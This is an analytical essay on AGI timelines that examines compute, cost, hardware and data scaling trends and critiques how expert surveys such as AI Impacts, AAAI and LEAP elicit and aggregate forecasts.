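Here C is the compute used in training. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by about 0.89, a cut of 11 percent, and the next 11 percent cut takes ten times as much again. Models with slightly lower loss turned out to be able to do much more, so developers could keep improving their models as long as they kept multiplying their compute. Compute can't keep multiplying forever, and how long it does depends on which resource runs out first.

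### How fast the inputs are growing

Most of the figures below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November. The figure for algorithmic efficiency dates from 2024, when Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the compute a language model needs to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months.

| Input | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute in leading language models' training runs (since 2020) | 5× |
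| Cost of training | 3.5× |
| AI chip performance per dollar (since 2023) | 1.49× |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold | 2.5× |
| Length of training runs (since 2020) | 1.4× |
| Algorithmic efficiency (2012–2023) | about 2.8× |

Multiplying the growth in cost by the growth in performance per dollar gives 3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2, which roughly matches the growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of that growth comes from spending more money and a quarter from better chips. Some of the money paid for running the chips longer. Epoch AI expects longer runs to stop helping around 2027, when the longest will last about nine months. Beyond that length, developers do better to wait for newer chips and methods before starting.

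Algorithmic efficiency is the hardest of these to measure. Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. But cheaper chips and price competition can also lower costs, so the estimate doesn't isolate algorithmic efficiency, and the range is too wide to be much use in a forecast.

### How much compute a brain is worth

The brain gives a rough idea of how much computing power intelligence requires. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods of estimating this in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations a machine performs each second. The method he trusts most assumes that perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross the brain's synapses each second and allows 1 to 100 operations for each, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith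 thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and he puts the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ at less than 10 percent.

One Nvidia H100, a 2022 chip that the industry still uses as a unit of computing power, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, or about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. If matching a brain takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, this site could match 1.5 million brains. It could match 15,000 if a brain takes 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and one even if a brain takes 10²¹.

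These are peak speeds, and Carlsmith warns that a machine also needs enough memory and fast enough access to it. If it had to store one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses, it would need 100 terabytes, the memory of more than a thousand H100s. A single chip could not hold that much data, even though it could do the arithmetic.

The greater difficulty is getting the right software, without which enough compute to run a mind is useless. Nobody knows how to write this software directly, so developers have to train it, which takes far more compute than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that takes about 10¹⁰ operations to label one picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train.

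Compute alone doesn't explain why machines learn less efficiently than people. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in thirty years (about 10⁹ seconds). Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 500 times as many. The person, however, started with a brain that evolution had already shaped for learning. Carlsmith's estimate is therefore good evidence against the claim that AGI needs more compute than anyone could build, but we can't use it to predict when engineers will find the right way to use that compute.

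### When the money runs out

Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts Epoch AI's data up to July 2026 and puts the most expensive training run at hundreds of millions of dollars. Take $500 million as a starting point. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so 1 percent of it is $1.2 trillion, or 2,400 times as much. If the cost of the largest run multiplies by g each year, the time until it reaches 1 percent of world output is:

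years = ln(2,400) / ln(g)

| Growth in cost per year | Basis | Year a single run costs 1 percent of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5× | Epoch AI's current trend | 2032 |
| 2.4× | Epoch AI's trend from 2016 to 2024 | 2035 |
| 2× | Poleg's tenfold rise since GPT-4 in 2023 | 2037 |

Growth in world output would delay these dates by about half a year at most. Starting from $1 billion instead of $500 million would bring the first date forward by about seven months. The growth rate affects the dates much more, and it is uncertain because companies rarely publish what their training runs cost. The rise in costs since GPT-4 may look slow partly because nobody outside the companies can estimate the cost of some expensive runs.

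The limit will affect developers sooner than the table suggests, because the final training run is a small part of what a model costs. CIO's *Final training of AI models is a fraction of their total cost* (2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI spent about 10 percent of a $5 billion research budget on final runs. Most of the rest went on scaling, basic research and producing artificial training data. At that ratio, a company whose largest run cost $120 billion would have a research budget equal to 1 percent of world output. At the fastest growth rate, this would happen in late 2030.

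Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projected that industry-wide spending on AI chips and data centres would approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. Much of this pays for work other than training leading models, such as serving users and recommending videos. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had only 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so they can grow faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share. If they start at 20 percent and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, they will have about 80 percent within five years.

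After that, they can grow only as fast as the total. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth would then require investment to more than double every year, even with better chips. Investment of $1 trillion in 2027 would have to exceed $8 trillion in 2030, or about 7 percent of today's world output. Spending that much is possible, but investors would need to see AI making the whole economy grow much faster. Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to stop if they refuse, because constant spending would still add chips and researchers could still find better methods.

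### Why AGI may come soon or much later

Many forecasters conclude that AGI will probably arrive either within about a decade or much later. Once spending on compute grows only as fast as the economy, at perhaps 3 percent a year, and compute per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year, total compute will grow about 1.5-fold a year. A tenfold increase would then take more than five years, compared with 17 months at the current rate.

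Suppose, for illustration, that each tenfold increase in compute has a 10 percent chance of producing AGI. If compute grows fivefold a year, the chance is about 7 percent a year, or 36 percent over six years. If growth then slows to 1.5-fold a year, the chance falls to about 2 percent a year, and it takes more than 22 years to accumulate another 36 percent chance. Someone who reaches the mid-2030s without AGI should therefore expect a long wait, even if they were right in 2026 to expect it soon.

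The argument is weakest where it assumes that the chance of AGI depends on compute. If AGI mainly requires a new idea, the number of people looking for that idea matters more, and that number won't suddenly level off when spending does. AI may also add to the research effort. According to Globaia, METR guessed in October 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the speedup. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause, but judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself.

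More help of this kind could keep progress fast after spending levels off. But AI systems that do research need chips too, as do the experiments they propose. The argument is a good reason to expect the yearly chance to fall at some point, but it doesn't reliably show when.

### Tim Dettmers's physical case, and Dan Fu's reply

The fall would be much steeper if chips stopped improving as well. Compute would then grow only as fast as the economy, and at 3 percent a year a tenfold increase takes 78 years. Tim Dettmers of the Allen Institute for AI, who is known for methods that let large models run on modest hardware, thinks chips have almost reached that point. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), Dettmers argues roughly as follows:

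1. Computers have to move data as well as calculate. Smaller transistors make calculation much cheaper, but they do less for movement, because data still has to travel between memory and the parts of the chip that calculate.
2. In every field, steady improvement requires exponentially growing resources.
3. Better chips used to supply that growth at a bearable cost. Performance per cost peaked around 2018, and later gains came from one-off features, such as less precise arithmetic, that chipmakers have now exhausted.
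4. Further scaling therefore costs exponentially more money and will become physically infeasible after one or two more years.
5. A superintelligent machine could not escape this by improving itself, because it would face the same diminishing returns.

Moving data can take far more energy than calculating with it. According to Hennessy's figures in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, fetching data from memory outside the chip takes 350 to 700 times as much energy as multiplying two 32-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that memory also accounts for 63 percent of the cost of AI chip components, up from 52 percent in early 2024.

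The claim that chips have stopped improving fits the evidence less well. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023. It barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. One-off features would produce jumps like this, so Dettmers could still be right that few such features remain. But he was wrong that chips peaked in 2018, and engineers have found new one-off features several times since.

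His deadline for the end of scaling falls between December 2026 and December 2027, so it is too early to tell whether he was right. He also suggested that Google's then-latest Gemini model might mark a plateau in AI progress, but the mathematical results of 2026 followed within a year.

Even if each improvement takes more resources than the last, we still wouldn't know how many more AGI requires. Dettmers compares computers with human brains, which he says cannot grow larger because a pregnant woman could not supply enough energy for both her own larger brain and her baby's. That limit doesn't apply to data centres, which run on electricity. A brain uses about 20 watts, so a one-gigawatt site draws as much power as about 50 million brains.

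Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Dettmers says true AGI must be able to do physical work, and that the data needed to train robots for it costs too much to collect. Even if he is right about the data, a machine could still do nearly all cognitive work, which is enough to count as AGI as most researchers use the term.

Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at Together AI, replied a week later. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument that developers waste most of the hardware they have. Leading training runs often use only about 20 percent of their chips' theoretical computing capacity, and systems that answer users often use less than 10 percent. Fu also points out that the models of 2025 had trained on older chips, so the effect of the newest and largest clusters had yet to appear. He expected further gains from training with 4-bit numbers, which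 can take only 16 values. *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a post from Nvidia's research division, reports that 4-bit training now achieves close to 16-bit accuracy.

Fu makes a good case that no limit is imminent, but he describes limited room for growth. Raising chip utilization from 20 percent to 100 percent would multiply useful compute by five, which is one year of growth at the recent rate. Developers will not get all of that, partly because chips sit idle while they wait for data from memory, as Dettmers would expect. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, which takes the possibility of an "intelligence explosion" seriously, also expects software, chip technology and chip production to reach limits eventually. Physics alone doesn't settle the dispute over whether AGI will come before those limits.

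### The supply of human writing

The supply of text for training is also limited. Epoch AI estimates, according to Longterm Wiki, that there are about 300 trillion tokens of high-quality text and that developers will use them up between 2026 and 2032. LeCun put a large model's training data at 20 to 30 trillion tokens. Our World in Data's *Hardware and energy cost to train notable AI systems* reported in 2024 that language models' datasets were tripling every year. At that rate, a dataset would grow from 30 trillion to 300 trillion tokens in about two years.

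Some sceptics thought the shortage was much worse. Dwarkesh Patel's *Will scaling work* sets out the case that AI needs 100,000 times more data than seems to exist, and that modest gains in efficiency could not close the gap. The obvious solution was for models to produce their own data. The Go program AlphaGo Zero had done this by playing 4.9 million games against itself, without studying any human games. However, most reasoning has no outcome as clear as a win in Go.

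Reinforcement learning has solved much of the shortage of training data for mathematics and programming, where a program can check each attempt. Nobody has to write new text, so compute partly replaces data, and developers mainly need enough compute to generate the attempts and enough tasks with reliable checks. Sceptics still have a good argument that data limits progress on tasks where success is hard to check.

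Dettmers himself has since shown that artificial data can be useful even when much of it is wrong. In January 2026 he described how his team took working code, picked a function at random and told a model that there was a bug somewhere downstream of it. There usually wasn't, but the model would find something to improve. The team turned that change into a bug report and had the model try again from the report. Instead of running tests, they checked how much the two changes overlapped. A smaller model trained on such data could rival or beat the larger one on the same code. The method still needs a capable model, so it is better evidence that skills can pass cheaply from one model to another than that models can learn new skills on their own.

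### Money, chips and power today

For now, developers are still getting more computing power, energy, data and money. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. In June, Epoch AI projected that by the third quarter, investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations, making them more dependent on lenders and investors. But in an August study of Anthropic's plans, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

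Chips are scarce enough that the hourly price of renting them rose by about 30 percent in early 2026. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, half the growth rate of training compute. Leading developers therefore cannot keep increasing training compute at its current rate indefinitely by outbidding other buyers.

Electricity is cheap compared with the chips that use it. Epoch AI found that energy made up only 2 to 6 percent of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4, so doubling its price would raise the total by at most 6 percent. The difficulty is getting enough power to one place quickly. A one-gigawatt data centre uses about as much power as a million American homes, costs $38 billion up front and takes about two years to build. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a developer starting a site now has to plan for 25 times today's compute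 by the time it opens.

But construction can speed up. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* forecast Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana for late 2029 or 2030. By November 2026, Epoch AI expected the site to have more than twice the capacity of Colossus 2 by January 2028.

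## What surveys of AI experts say about when, and whether

Forecasters can't derive a date for AGI from trends in computing power, because nobody knows how much computing power AGI needs. Surveys instead collect AI researchers' estimates of when it will arrive. These estimates depend heavily on how the surveyors word the question and combine the answers. Most surveyors also ask only when AGI will arrive, which leaves respondents little room to say that it won't.

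### The AI Impacts surveys

The best-known series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. It asked people who had recently published at leading AI conferences to estimate when AI would reach various milestones. The first two rounds surveyed people who had published at two conferences, and the 2023 round expanded this to five conferences and a journal.

| Round | Respondents | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of full automation of labour |
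|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) barely changed in the six years after 2016. It then moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. In the 2023 forecast, HLMI had a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2027.

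Forecasts for narrower tasks did not all move the same way. Grace and colleagues report that for 15 of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey, researchers in the later rounds gave later dates. In 2023, researchers gave 33 of 39 tasks at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years. The six exceptions included solving a Millennium Prize problem. Three years later, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems.

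AI Impacts ran a fourth round of its survey in 2024, but its *FAQ* on the survey's methods still listed the results as "coming soon" in June 2026. The latest published answers therefore predate "reasoning" models such as o3, and were given well before the AI results of 2026.

### Why two similar questions gave such different dates

In every round, respondents put a 50% chance of full automation more than 60 years later than a 50% chance of HLMI. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to one question or the other, so they never had to reconcile the two dates. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about tasks (HLMI) and 774 answered the one about occupations (full automation).

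The questions differed in more than the words "task" and "occupation". Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so people who expected a war or an economic collapse might have given later dates for full automation. The raw answers suggest that this explains little of the gap. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reports that respondents asked for the chance of arrival within 20 years gave an average of 34.7 percent for HLMI and 12.3 percent for full automation. To explain the whole difference, disruption would have to prevent automation in about 65 percent of the cases where it would otherwise have arrived (1 − 12.3/34.7). It is hard to believe that AI researchers think a disaster on that scale is so likely within 20 years.

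The order of the questions is a more plausible explanation. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a late date for automating all of them. Respondents to the HLMI question had no such prompt and may have pictured more typical tasks. This is only a guess, but it is consistent with the gap appearing in every round, since the questions hardly changed.

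Another difference in wording had a large effect. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for each milestone to become 10, 50 and 90 percent likely. The other half estimated the probability that each milestone would arrive within three given periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. In 2023 the first group's answers put a 50 percent chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. AI Impacts also asked researchers how far their own area had come toward human-level performance since they started working in it. Extending those rates of progress gave a median of 19 years.

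Wording can matter even more when the probabilities are small. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, cites a 2023 survey about human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5 percent when people gave a percentage, but about 1 in 15 million when they gave odds after reading examples of rare events, such as being struck by lightning. AI Impacts knows of only one study that found an effect this extreme, so it may not be typical.

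This suggests that many of the researchers had no settled date in mind and worked one out from cues in the question. A difference of a few years between two surveys' forecasts therefore means very little unless the wording was identical.

Readers usually see only the earlier of the two dates. Adamczewski checked the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or full automation. All seven gave the HLMI date, and only one also gave the date for full automation. Sarma and colleagues pair the survey's HLMI result with the older definition of the term, which is much easier to meet.

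### How the answers become one date

No respondent in 2023 gave the forecast "50 percent by 2047" on behalf of the field. AI Impacts calculated it as follows:

1. Each respondent supplied three pairs of a time and a probability, for example 10 percent within 10 years, 50 percent within 25 and 90 percent within 60.
2. A computer fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, showing the probability of arrival by every future year. The curve was a gamma distribution, a standard form with two adjustable numbers.
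3. For each year, the computer averaged the probabilities from everyone's curves.
4. The year in which this average reached 50 percent became the headline date.

A curve with two adjustable numbers usually can't pass through three points. Adamczewski found some bad fits. One respondent gave a 90 percent chance within 150 years, but the curve fitted to their answers showed 99.98 percent. When he used curves that matched every answer exactly, though, the pooled forecast hardly changed.

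Averaging has a much larger effect. Suppose five people give the chance of full automation by some year as 0, 5, 10, 90 and 95 percent. The mean is 40 percent and the median is 10 percent, and neither describes the group well. Adamczewski found a similar split in the real answers about full automation by 2080 or 2100, with one large cluster of respondents near zero and another near 100 percent. The "even chance" in 2116 therefore mostly reflects disagreement between people who are confident that full automation will have happened by then and people who are confident that it won't have.

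Adamczewski prefers the median, although he says he has very little confidence that it is better than the mean. He also combines the two questions into a single forecast, giving them equal weight.

| Question | Pooling method | 20 percent chance | 50 percent chance | 80 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

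The 2110 in the second row comes from his recalculation and differs slightly from the published 2116. Combining the forecasts keeps people from picking whichever date suits them. But if the two groups of respondents were picturing different things, the combined date of 2073 isn't a forecast of either.

His most useful suggestion is to show how much the respondents disagree. In the combined data, a quarter of them gave automation less than a 1 percent chance by 2048, and another quarter gave it more than 60 percent. The narrow band around the average in the published graphs shows how precisely the survey measured that average, but some readers may have taken it for the range of expert opinion. The band gets narrower as more people respond, however much they disagree.

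### Whether the surveys leave room for "never"

AI Impacts fits a gamma curve to each answer, and because a gamma curve always climbs towards 100 percent over time, the method turns every answer, however sceptical, into a prediction that general AI will eventually be achieved.

A hypothetical respondent might give HLMI a 20 percent chance within 10 years, 30 percent within 20 and 40 percent within 40, and think that if it hasn't arrived by then, it never will. A gamma curve that passes within a percentage point of all three answers reaches 50 percent after about 65 years and 90 percent after about 390. It leaves out the respondent's 60 percent chance of "never" because the three answers don't reveal it. A curve that levelled off at 40 percent would fit them just as well. Choosing a different distribution over dates wouldn't help, since every such distribution adds up to 100 percent. The only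 remedy is to ask people directly whether they think HLMI will ever happen.

The 2116 date for full automation deserves less trust than the 2047 date for HLMI, even apart from the problem with wording. The HLMI date was 24 years away, within the 40 years that the survey asked about. The full automation date was 93 years away, and half of the people who answered that question gave probabilities only for the next 50 years, so the rest of their forecast came from the shape of the curve.

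The respondents who had to give years were asked when the probability would reach 90 percent, and anyone who thought it never would had no sensible number to give. Some apparently entered enormous numbers. The mean wait for an even chance of full automation was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70. Roughly 390 people answered this version, so three answers of 100 million years would be enough to produce a mean of about that size. These people may have meant "never", but there is no way to confirm that from the data.

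An earlier survey did let respondents answer "never" instead of giving a year. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) questioned several groups of AI researchers and theorists in 2012 and 2013, using the easier definition based on most human professions. The median respondent expected the chance of such a machine to reach 50 percent between 2040 and 2050 and 90 percent by 2075. About 16 percent answered "never" for the 90 percent level, meaning they saw more than a 10 percent chance that such a machine would never arrive. Only about 4 percent answered "never" for the 50 percent level, meaning they thought it more likely than not that it would never arrive. Müller and Bostrom excluded the "never" answers when calculating the dates, which made the dates look somewhat earlier and firmer than the full set of opinions.

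### The AAAI survey on scaling

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey that sceptics still often quote. Voss (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that 76 percent of the 475 researchers surveyed thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Voss links this to diminishing returns from hardware and a shortage of good training data.

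The question was about one method, so a researcher who expects AGI within ten years could still give this answer if they think it will require a new idea. The result doesn't mean that three quarters of AI researchers think AGI is impossible, or even far away.

It is also unclear which methods count as "current approaches". For most of the time before the survey, scaling meant training larger models on more text. Developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, longer reasoning before a model responds, and software that saves a model's notes and reasoning. Someone who agrees with the 76 percent could argue that these methods are at least some of the missing ideas. A critic could reply that scaling now means using these methods, and that the underlying models are still large neural networks trained on text.

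Results from 2026 weaken several of the reasons people had for answering "unlikely". Models trained in this way have solved famous open problems and learned unfamiliar games efficiently. They still can't reliably do most of an employee's job, so the AAAI respondents could yet be right about AGI itself. But the respondents answered before seeing any of these results, so it would be a mistake to quote the figure as current expert opinion.

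### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

A more recent source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year project. It puts new questions every month to AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers. Members of the public also answer them, as do superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's first full report, says the aim is to track what these groups believe about AI and why. Returning to the same people makes changes of opinion easier to detect than in the AI Impacts surveys, which drew a new sample each time.

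Wave 8 ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and asked about AGI directly. The main text of Forecasting Research's summary gives the question's definition of AGI, which uses a 90th-percentile professional as the benchmark and limits cost. A footnote instead describes a commercial system that beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That definition requires more skill but sets no condition on cost.

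Panellists first gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert said 80 percent. Panellists then gave the year in which they expected this, assuming it happens. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median year of 2047.

People often quote 2050 without the condition, which makes the experts sound more confident than they were. Multiplying the two parts gives a rough unconditional forecast:

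| By the end of | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Rough overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25 percent | 0.8 × 0.25 = 20 percent |
| 2050 | 50 percent | 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 percent |
| 2065 | 75 percent | 0.8 × 0.75 = 60 percent |
| 2099 | 100 percent | 80 percent |

On these figures, the overall chance passes 50 percent in the late 2050s. This estimate is rough, because the product of two medians isn't always the median of the products. Suppose three panellists put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 60, 80 and 90 percent, and the chance that it arrives by 2050, if it arrives before 2100, at 50, 20 and 70 percent. The medians are 80 and 50 percent, which multiply to 40 percent. But multiplying each panellist's two answers gives 30, 16 and 63 percent, with a median of 30. The results differ because the panellist with the middle answer to one question may not have the middle answer to the other.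 Finding the true median would require the individual answers.

The remaining 20 percent covers several futures. AGI might be impossible, or it might arrive in 2130. War or regulation might prevent it, or the panel might fail to agree that a system meets the definition. The median expert therefore gives at most a 20 percent chance that AGI never arrives, and presumably a lower chance that it is impossible.

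These dates are surprisingly late compared with the AI Impacts result. LEAP's definition of AGI is easier to meet than HLMI on both physical work and price, so AGI should come earlier. Yet the panel put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40 percent, lower than the 50 percent by 2047 that AI researchers gave HLMI in 2023, even though the panel answered after two and a half more years of rapid progress. Some of the gap may arise because LEAP includes economists and policy researchers, and because its AGI has to be on sale and recognised by most of the panel. But the effects of question wording in the AI Impacts surveys are large enough to explain all of it.

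Wave 8 also included a question about which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040, but Forecasting Research's summary doesn't report the answers.

### How much the panel expects AI to change society

Respondents in the same wave forecast how important AI will be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7 (a "technology of the decade"), electricity is at level 8 (a "technology of the century"), agriculture is at level 9 (a "technology of the millennium"), and the rise of humans is at level 10.

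Experts on average gave AI a 35 percent chance of being at level 8 by 2040, 24 percent for level 9 and 11 percent for level 10. The remaining 30 percent was for AI being less important than electricity. Superforecasters gave nearly the same answers for the top three levels, and the public expected AI to be less important than experts did.

These levels don't correspond exactly to transformative AI, which is defined by comparison with the industrial revolution. If the industrial revolution ranks somewhere between electricity and agriculture, the experts put the chance of transformative AI by 2040 between 35 percent (levels 9 and 10) and 70 percent (levels 8 to 10). They think the single most likely outcome is an impact like electricity's. Narayanan and Kapoor use electricity as an example of a "normal" technology, so someone could agree with both them and the panel's central forecast.

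Opinion has moved towards larger effects. The panel had answered the same question nine months earlier, and 264 experts and superforecasters took part both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The share of experts who thought "technology of the century" was the most likely level grew from 38 to 53 percent. Individual answers changed more than these averages did. About 15 percent of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11 percent lowered theirs by more than one level.

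In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the median respondent gave a 20 percent chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years of the arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and an 80 percent chance within thirty years. Most respondents therefore thought general AI would probably change the pace of technology, but not immediately.

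Wave 8 closed before the summer when GPT-6 Astra solved ARC-AGI-3, and before the proofs that followed. The next two waves covered other subjects and did not update the AGI dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* presents Wave 9, which covered catastrophes, cybercrime and the decline of democracies. Wave 10 covered possible benefits, and the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports forecasts that include a ten-year rise in life expectancy if AI advances rapidly.

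Some forecasters outside the panel have since changed their minds a great deal. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI would outperform the best human AI researchers sometime in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. The most bullish of them had previously put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%. Their change of mind shows that forecasts from the spring may be out of date, but not how far the panel would move, because they already expected much faster progress than the typical LEAP expert.

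### Predicting what other panellists will say

LEAP's panelists are asked to predict the panel's own future opinion on AGI, so that their answers can eventually be scored. This kind of question caused problems in the panel's first wave, in 2025.

In that wave, panellists read three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. They predicted what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each one as the best match to reality. On average, the experts predicted 23 percent for rapid progress and 28 percent for slow. The institute at first reported these figures as the probabilities experts gave to the scenarios.

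Bouchard pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. An election forecast that gives a candidate 55 percent of the vote may imply a 90 percent chance of winning. Bouchard also gave the example of asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a volcano has erupted. They will nearly all agree, so someone who puts the chance of an eruption slightly above 50 percent should answer close to 100 percent, and someone who puts it slightly below should answer close to zero.

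Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, defended the design, partly because it lets the institute reward accuracy on a question that otherwise has no agreed answer. The institute nevertheless changed the wording in December 2025, after the blogger titotal also objected. The report now says the average expert thinks 23 percent of panellists will choose the rapid scenario.

The AGI question in Wave 8 avoids this error because it asks for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, which will either happen or not. But this event is still a vote, so a panellist who is sure a suitable system will exist in 2045 but expects colleagues to argue about it for five years should answer 2050. The arguments over whether Astra is AGI suggest such a delay is likely, so the panel's dates may be somewhat later than its members' own dates for the technology.

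Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario assumed substantial progress. In it, AI does about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and some homes have robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher. No option described AI that had barely improved since 2025, so anyone who expected a plateau had to choose one that went further. The options may also have made substantial progress seem like the least that respondents could reasonably expect. Murphy replied that "best matching" covers anything slower than the slow scenario, and that some panellists thought AI had already reached that scenario.

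In the slow scenario, AI would rarely find new solutions to difficult problems by 2030, but it has already done better than that in mathematics. The objection to the survey's design still applies, because respondents can't say how likely a plateau is unless it is one of the options.

### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

Fifteen percent of the researchers AI Impacts reached in 2023 responded, which it argues is normal for such a large survey. To avoid attracting only people with strong opinions, it took steps such as describing the subject vaguely in the invitation, as the future of AI progress, and offering every participant $50. About 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it.

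AI Impacts also compared the people who responded to its survey with those who didn't. Women were about two thirds as likely to respond as the average person contacted, authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely, and people who took their first degree in Asia were 84 percent as likely. People with Asian degrees also expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than those with North American degrees. Correcting only for their lower response rate would make the forecast slightly earlier.

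These checks cover only what AI Impacts could look up, which did not include opinions about AGI. In 2024 it gave people who declined the survey a link where they could explain why. Only 12 out of tens of thousands did so, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent the consequences they expected from this kind of research. The sample is far too small to estimate how many sceptics decline.

A deeper problem is who gets surveyed. People who think AI is a dead end are less likely to build a career in it, and Sarma and colleagues list this among the reasons expert surveys may be too optimistic about the field. The effect is easiest to see when people volunteer. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in its open online survey the year before gave a median date of 2030 for AI that beats people at every cognitive task. That definition sounds at least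 as demanding as LEAP's, yet the median is about twenty years earlier than the LEAP experts' conditional date.

Company leaders give even earlier dates. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* contrasts the panel's first results with predictions by Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk. In January 2025, Amodei expected AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Musk had predicted that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. Both run companies that need investors to pay for computing power years before it earns anything, and predicting that AGI will arrive soon helps persuade them.

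Leaders of AI companies also see unreleased models before anyone else, so their financial interest is a reason to discount what they say but not to ignore it. Academics have interests too, since a researcher whose method competes with large language models for funding and students stands to gain if scaling fails, and the AAAI question was about whether scaling would succeed.

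## Calculated forecasts, bets and their record

Some forecasters calculate the chance of AGI from stated assumptions. Readers can change an assumption and see how the result changes, whereas survey answers rarely show how respondents reached them. Two such calculations suggest that AGI is a long way off. One starts from how long researchers have already tried to build it, and the other multiplies the probabilities of all the conditions that must be met.

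### The base rate

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagines someone who has been isolated since 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College founded the field of AI. This person has since learned only how much effort went into AI research each year and that nobody has built AGI, which Davidson defines as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost. He asks how likely this person should think it is that AGI will be built by a given date.

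The classic tool for such questions is the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace applied to whether the sun will rise tomorrow. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and starts by assuming that every value of that chance is equally likely. After n failures in a row:

P(no success in the next m years) = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

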